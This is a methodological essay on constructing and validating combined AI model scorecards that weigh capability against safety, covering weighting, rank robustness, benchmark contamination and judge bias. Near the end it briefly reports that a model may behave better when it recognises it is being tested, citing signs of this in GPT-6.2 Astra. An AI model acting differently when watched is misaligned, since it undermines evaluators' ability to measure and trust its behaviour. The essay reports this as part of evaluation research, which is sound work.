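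For a buyer, screening models and then ranking them is often more practical than using a full profile of scores. The firm sets minimum scores for the failures it can't tolerate, then compares the models that pass on the work it needs done. This way it doesn't have to decide how many coding tasks are worth one leaked medical record, though it still has to choose the minimum scores.

Another option is a capability-adjusted safety score, which compares a model's safety with the level its capability would predict. The usual method fits a line through many models and reports how far each is above or below it. For the three invented models, the line is safety = 130 − capability. It fits perfectly, so all three get an adjusted score of 0, although their hazards range from 4 to 54. A regulator therefore can't use the adjusted score to identify which model is dangerous. Someone judging a developer's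 safety research can use it to help assess whether the developer has done better on safety than others with equally capable models, but the result depends on which other models the publisher used to fit the line.

Some publishers let readers choose the weights. The Systemic Risk Index has a slider for how much capability counts against a model:

score = safety^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

The score depends only on safety at w = 0 and only on lack of capability at w = 1. Suppose a capable, well-protected model scores 90 for both capability and safety, while a weaker one scores 40 for capability and 60 for safety. At w = 0, the capable model leads by 90 to 60. They tie when w is about 0.18, and at w = 0.5 the weaker model leads by 60 to 30. Moving the slider shows readers that the ranking depends on a judgement about capability.

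The capability figure comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which causes two problems. The index covers general skills such as office work, while a measure of biological or cyber risk should test the abilities an attacker would use, as Concordia AI's platform does. The index's scale also changes between versions. With a safety score of 80 and w at 0.5, a revision like the one that took Claude Fable 5 from 60 to 50 would raise a model's rating from 57 to 63, making it look safer even though the model hadn't changed.

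Readers can also switch between counting all of a model's answers and counting only its worst answer to each question. Counting only the worst answers lowered the scores of the 18 models by 14 to 37 points. This setting suits a reader who expects determined attackers, who will keep rewording a request until one version works.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate how well they understood it. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent. Fifteen agreed that the dashboard had encouraged them to try different settings. The volunteers were a convenience sample, and nobody tested whether their understanding was correct. Still, the results suggest that people using a slider learn how a score moves more easily than they learn what it leaves out.

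Jung and colleagues built a similar tool for Arena's votes. Users select the kinds of prompts that matter to them and adjust how much each counts, and the ranking updates to match. In a study, the tool helped ten practitioners look beyond the overall ranking and relate the results to their own needs.

Adjustable weights can stop being useful when there are too many of them. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for the governance of AI systems that control robots, has 22, and few readers could give a reason for each. Ready-made profiles are easier to use. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) offers seven, including one called "Safety Priority". That profile gives 25% of the weight to whether a model reasons without contradicting itself and 5% to whether it gives the same answer every time, because the researchers consider contradictions more important in a safety review. They state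 this reason, so readers can disagree with it.

Users who set their own weights can also rationalise a choice they have already made. Someone who favours Model A can lower the weight of safety until A comes first, then present the result as an objective comparison. Asking users to set their weights and pass marks before they see the models' names would make this harder and keep the names from influencing the weights.

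## How can a combined scorecard be tested before it is relied on?

It makes sense to run the easiest tests first. Recalculating the scorecard with different weights needs only the scores a builder already has, while comparing those scores with how the models perform in real work can take months. Before seeing each result, the builder should write down what would count as a pass, because almost any result is easy to excuse afterwards.

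### Do the ranks survive other reasonable choices?

Suppose Model A scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, and Model B scores 70 and 75. If capability has a weight of w and safety has the rest, their totals are:

- Model A: 80w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 20w
- Model B: 70w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 5w

A leads only if 25w is more than 15, so w, the weight on capability, must be above 0.6. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. A builder who would accept any capability weight from 0.4 to 0.7 can't call either model better overall, but can report that B leads across two thirds of that range.

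The weight at which the ranking flips also depends on how the scores are scaled. Suppose that capability scores across all models run from 20 to 100, and safety scores run from 50 to 80. After min-max scaling, A's 10-point lead in capability becomes 0.125 and B's 15-point lead in safety becomes 0.5. A then leads only if the weight on capability is above 0.8. A builder therefore needs to vary the weights and the scaling together. The builder also needs to leave out each indicator in turn.

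Saisana and D'Hombres (2008), in *Higher Education Rankings*, did this for 88 universities that appeared in both the THES ranking and the Shanghai ranking, which covers research performance. They pooled the twelve indicators from the two rankings and re-ranked the universities under 130 scenarios, each with a different combination of indicators, weights and aggregation rule. Then they counted how often each university landed in each band of five places:

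| University | Median rank | Share of scenarios in its most common band |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 1 | 100% |
| Pennsylvania | 13 | 100% |
| Duke | 25 | 35% |
| Washington University in St. Louis | 49 | 16% |
| Texas A&M | 84 | 77% |

(The last band, from 81st to 88th, has eight places.)

Washington University appeared in at least ten different bands, so its rank of 49th carries almost no information. Saisana and D'Hombres concluded that about 50 of the 88 universities had no meaningful rank. Harvard's rank is much more secure, but that doesn't prove it is the best university, because the indicators favour old, large universities that are strong in the sciences. Changing the weights can't account for qualities the indicators leave out.

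They propose that a ranking should pass when most institutions have a range of ranks narrow enough for a meaningful classification, and that the publisher should keep revising the indicators until then. The pass condition is sound, but revising the indicators to meet it is risky. The easiest way to make the scenarios agree is to drop whichever indicator conflicts with the others, and in a combined scorecard that might well be safety. A builder should choose the indicators before running the scenarios, and publish the ranges even if they are wide.

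Which AI model ranks first can depend on the choice of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's main index but trailed it 164 to 167 on the software engineering version. A claim that Astra was the best model overall would therefore not have held for someone buying a coding assistant. Both gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance.

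### How much of a lead is luck?

The winner's curse is the tendency of a top score to overstate the winner's true performance. A benchmark score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and the model in first place has probably been lucky with them. If ten equally good models would each solve 75% of an endless supply of tasks, each score on a 500-task benchmark would have a standard error of 1.9 points. If the models' luck were independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. The overstatement is smaller for real models because they attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones.

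Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the overstatement by repeatedly drawing tasks at random from the benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks, the steps are:

1. Draw 268 tasks, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the winner of that draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
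4. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because a smaller sample exaggerates luck.

The usual version of this method draws as many tasks as the benchmark contains, but it can fail when models are tied or nearly tied, which is when luck matters most.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified both scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. That 0.9-point drop is larger than seven of the 13 rises in the leaderboard's top score in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks.

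To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The first-placed model's score was too high by 2.38 points on average before the correction and off by 0.73 afterwards. The correction is itself an estimate, and for SWE-bench Verified it rose to between 1.1 and 1.2 points in separate robustness checks.

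The same random draws produce a range of plausible ranks for each model. Xu and colleagues put neighbouring models in one tier if their ranges overlap. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries share the top tier when the ranges cover 80% of the draws, and 24 do when they cover 95%. A scorecard could reasonably pass the test if its publisher names a single best model only when that model is alone in the top tier. Otherwise the publisher can name the whole tier or add tasks, although halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

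In the earlier example, suppose each of the four scores for A and B has a standard error of 2 points. With equal weights, the gap between the totals also has a standard error of 2, so B's lead of 2.5 is only 1.25 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Publishers rarely report this kind of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The method in *SOTA or Luck?* accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks. A model's score can also change when it repeats the same tasks or when a different judge marks its answers.

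### Do the component tests measure what they should?

The first step is to read the questions in each benchmark, before doing any statistics. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had recently reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four. Even correct questions can represent a subject poorly. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

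The statistical test compares at least two qualities, each measured in at least two ways. Psychologists call the result a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The invented correlations below show what a builder would hope to see for refusal of harmful requests and for reasoning:

| | Refusal, multiple choice | Refusal, AI judge | Reasoning, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, AI judge | **0.7** | | |
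| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Reasoning, AI judge | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |

The two bold cells should be the highest because they compare the same quality measured in different ways. The 0.3 cells compare different qualities measured in the same way. If these were as high as the bold cells, the scores would reflect the format at least as much as the quality. The 0.1 cells compare different qualities measured in different ways and should be the lowest, although general capability can raise all of these numbers.

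Real benchmarks often fail this test. When Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by how similarly they ranked models, a multiple-choice refusal test was grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that used an AI judge. Among tests of social bias, the gender and race versions of one benchmark agreed more closely than two different benchmarks on gender did. Sharing a format added 0.275 to the correlation between two benchmarks, compared with 0.138 for sharing a subject. Existing benchmarks don't pair every subject with every format, so the two effects are harder to separate than they would be in a purpose-built experiment.

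For a single component, the same researchers offer a simpler check:

relabelling score = average correlation with tests of the suspected quality − average correlation with tests of the named quality

Both averages ignore minus signs, so a strong inverse relationship counts as much as a strong positive one. A component passes if its relabelling score is clearly below zero. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, passed easily, scoring between −0.62 and −0.52 when the suspected quality was reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. BBQ failed because its score for reasoning was +0.15, as reported earlier.

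Collecting all the data took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips, but Desai and colleagues have published it. The builder of a new test can run it on some of their 53 models and compare the results with the published ones at much lower cost. At present, few builders make even basic comparisons. In the review of 445 benchmarks, 53% of the papers gave some evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 35% compared it with others on a similar subject. (The exact percentages are uncertain, because when two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately.)

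These checks work better on the separate parts of a scorecard than on the total. A safety score needn't correlate with a capability score, but it has to agree with other measures of safety.

### Does the score predict real outcomes?

One way to test a combined scorecard is to check whether its scores predict an outcome that the builder chose in advance, for models that the builder didn't use in designing the scorecard. The scores should also predict that outcome better than a simple measure, such as the model's release date.

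For capability, one candidate is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra had similar scores on Epoch's index, 174 and 169, but Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Fable 5.2 reported scores of 41.3% and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index.

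This looks like a failure of Epoch's index, but it needn't be. Epoch's formula relates a score to capability through a benchmark's slope. These two results imply a slope of:

(ln(0.413 ÷ 0.587) − ln(0.21 ÷ 0.79)) ÷ (174 − 169) = 0.19

That is close to ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. On a benchmark this steep, five more points of capability are enough to double a low score. The index ranked the two models correctly, but a reader would not have guessed from scores of 174 and 169 that one could do about twice as many of the jobs. Publishers could explain what a five-point gap means on a test of real work.

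Two results can't test the formula, because some slope will always fit them. Claude Opus 5.5 provides a third. It shared first place with GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's index in October, as Mantell and Stewart reported, and like Astra it scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. This is a small success for Epoch's index, and results from models that score much lower would be a harder test.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) also tested six models on 11 tasks from Epoch staff's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked them by the standards they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%, although Astra was slightly ahead on Epoch's index at the time. Eleven tasks are too few to detect a small difference between models. If a model's marks had a standard deviation of 25 points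 across tasks, its average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two at the top of its index. An index can therefore be a fair guide to which model is best without showing whether that model is good enough. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because benchmarks often compare new models with older ones instead of with people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for the benchmarks.

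The builder has to choose the outcome in advance because tests of real work can disagree too. GPT-6.2 Astra tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis', according to the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments, it was 5.5 points ahead in OpenAI's figures, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Someone who picked the outcome afterwards could use these results to support either index. (Fable's score there also left out nine of the 122 tasks. Including them would close the gap only if Fable scored about 75 points higher on those nine than on the rest.)

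Part of a scorecard may predict something that the total doesn't. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where its predecessor had trailed on Epoch's specialised index. The two results are for different versions of the model, but they suggest that the weakness is real and that a buyer of coding tools should look at the separate software engineering score.

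There are fewer outcomes against which to test a safety score. Possible outcomes include confirmed misuse per million conversations, unauthorised actions in the logs of deployed agents, leaks of customers' data, and the number of jailbreaks that outsiders find in the year after release. Developers and their customers hold most of these records and have little reason to publish them. Popular models also have more incidents because more people use them, so counts should be adjusted for use. And just as hospitals that check more carefully for blood clots find more of them, developers that monitor their models closely will record more incidents than those that don't.

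Serious failures are also rare, which makes models hard to compare. Suppose one agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks and another once in 200,000. After a million tasks each, they would have about 10 and 5 incidents, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Near misses are more common, so counting them would allow a comparison sooner, but only if they have the same causes as the serious failures. Until such data exist, the publisher of a safety score shouldn't present it as a forecast of harm, even if it passes the other tests here.

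### How many points is a name worth?

If any part of a scorecard depends on judgement, the builder can measure the effect of reputation by having raters mark the same outputs with the true name, a false name and no name. Each person should see a text only once, under a label chosen at random. An AI judge can mark every version in separate sessions. An invented result for two models might look like this, with ratings out of 100:

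| Text written by | No name | Labelled as A | Labelled as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 76 | 69 |
| Model B | 72 | 78 | 71 |

B's text scores 2 points higher than A's in every column. A's name adds 6 points in each row and B's name subtracts 1, so reputation alone gives A a 7-point advantage. A would win 76 to 71 if both texts carried their true names. If these ratings made up 20% of the total score, the names would shift the gap between the two totals by 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 points in A's favor.

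The scorecard should pass only if the whole 95% interval for that shift is within a set limit, such as half a point. Requiring only that the effect not be statistically significant would make it easier to pass with a small experiment, which can hardly detect anything. If the effect of a label on a text's rating has a standard deviation of 10 points, 400 texts give an interval of about ±1 point on the ratings, or ±0.2 on the total.

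Based on the earlier estimates for AI judges, names could shift a total by 0.3 to 1.8 points when the judged test has 15% of the weight, so some scorecards would pass and others would fail. A builder needs to run this check with its own judges and kind of text, and repeat it whenever it replaces a judge.

### Can a developer raise the score without improving the model?

The main defence against training for a test is to keep some of the questions private. *Measuring what Matters* recommends this for any benchmark, and gives the school mathematics test GSM8K as an example. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because the original questions were in the models' training data.

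The private questions may simply be harder, so a builder should compare each model's drop with the average drop:

excess drop = (public score − private score) − average of that difference across all models

If models score 4 points lower on average on private questions than on public ones, and one model scores 15 lower, its excess drop is 11 points. With 500 public and 200 private questions and scores of around 60%, the standard error is about 4 points, so an excess drop of 11 would be hard to explain by chance. A model fails if its excess drop is clearly above zero, and the publisher should then use only its private score. This comparison misses cheating that benefits every model equally. Including some models that predate the public questions would help reveal it.

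Private questions also become less reliable with repeated use. Each time a developer adjusts its model in response to a score, the model fits those questions a little better, even if nobody at the company has read them. The scorecard's builder therefore has to replace some of the questions regularly.

A developer could also submit one version of a model and sell another. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe how to check for this by comparing a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with answers collected earlier from the advertised model. They allow for some mismatch, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

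A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and none of these checks can rule that out. OpenAI saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it did with GPT-6 Astra, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### A full audit

The most thorough example of such testing comes from economics. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, wanted to know how fast the price of AI had fallen for a given level of quality, which required a measure of quality. He estimated the capability of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores with a method similar to Epoch's. Ten older benchmarks, called anchors, linked the scores of older and newer models. Before running the audit, he registered four questions and how he would test each one:

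| Question | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scores reflect capability? | Whether each anchor works the same way for models from different years | Failed: six of nine testable anchors did not |
| Do the results extend beyond these benchmarks? | Patterns in the scores that one ability can't explain | Not established: too many missing scores |
| Does the scale agree with outside measures? | Release dates, Arena and Epoch's index | Passed |
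| Is the scale precise enough for its purpose? | Margins of error at each level of capability | Passed |

An anchor fails if models of equal estimated capability score differently on it depending on when they were released. Newer models may have trained on the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Zhu therefore treats the six failures only as consistent with contamination.

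The third result was a rank correlation of 0.93 between his scale and Epoch's index across 504 models. He gives it little credit because almost any competent measure would pass this test. A stricter check used answers to individual questions from five benchmarks. The ranking of models on chess puzzles had almost no correlation with the scale (0.098). The fourth result was that the scale was most precise for the best models, because they take more tests. This surprised him, as he had expected it to be least precise for them.

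Zhu then removed the six suspect anchors and recalculated everything. The ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new versions, but the distances between models did change. A builder who compared only the ranks would have missed the effect on Zhu's estimate of how fast prices fell. When he treated the capability estimates as exact, the price of a given level of quality fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% a year without the six.

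The size of that change is uncertain. His registered method, which allows for error in the capability estimates, gave 40% and 29%, and that difference could be due to chance. He notes that this method tends to understate the link between capability and price, and that the data can't show which method is right. Removing the anchors also doesn't confirm that they were contaminated, because his own audit had selected them.

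A combined scorecard has the same weakness, because a weighted average depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. Suppose removing some suspect benchmarks cut Model A's capability lead over Model B from 10 points to 5. A would still be ahead on capability, but it would need a capability weight above 0.75 to lead overall, up from 0.6.

The audit is also a good example of how to depart from a plan. Zhu had set a rule under which his results would run to August 2026. He then noticed that the August data came from a different source, which made prices seem to drop, so he ended the series in July. He reports both results, a fall of 52% a year with August and 40% without it, so readers can see how much the decision mattered.

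### A checklist

Before publishing a combined scorecard, a builder should be able to answer yes to these questions:

1. Does the scorecard name the decision it is for, and did the builder set the pass conditions before seeing the results?
2. Can readers see every component score, its stated weight and its effective weight?
3. Does each model have a range of ranks that covers other defensible weights, scales and sets of indicators?
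4. Does the publisher name a single winner only when that model is alone in the top tier?
5. Does each component agree more closely with other tests of the same quality than with tests of a different one, even when the scoring formats differ?
6. Does the total predict an outcome chosen in advance, and do so better than release date alone?
7. Has the builder swapped the names on judged outputs and published the effect in points on the total?
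8. Do private questions give roughly the same results as public ones for every model?
9. Do the gaps between models, as well as their order, survive the removal of suspect benchmarks?
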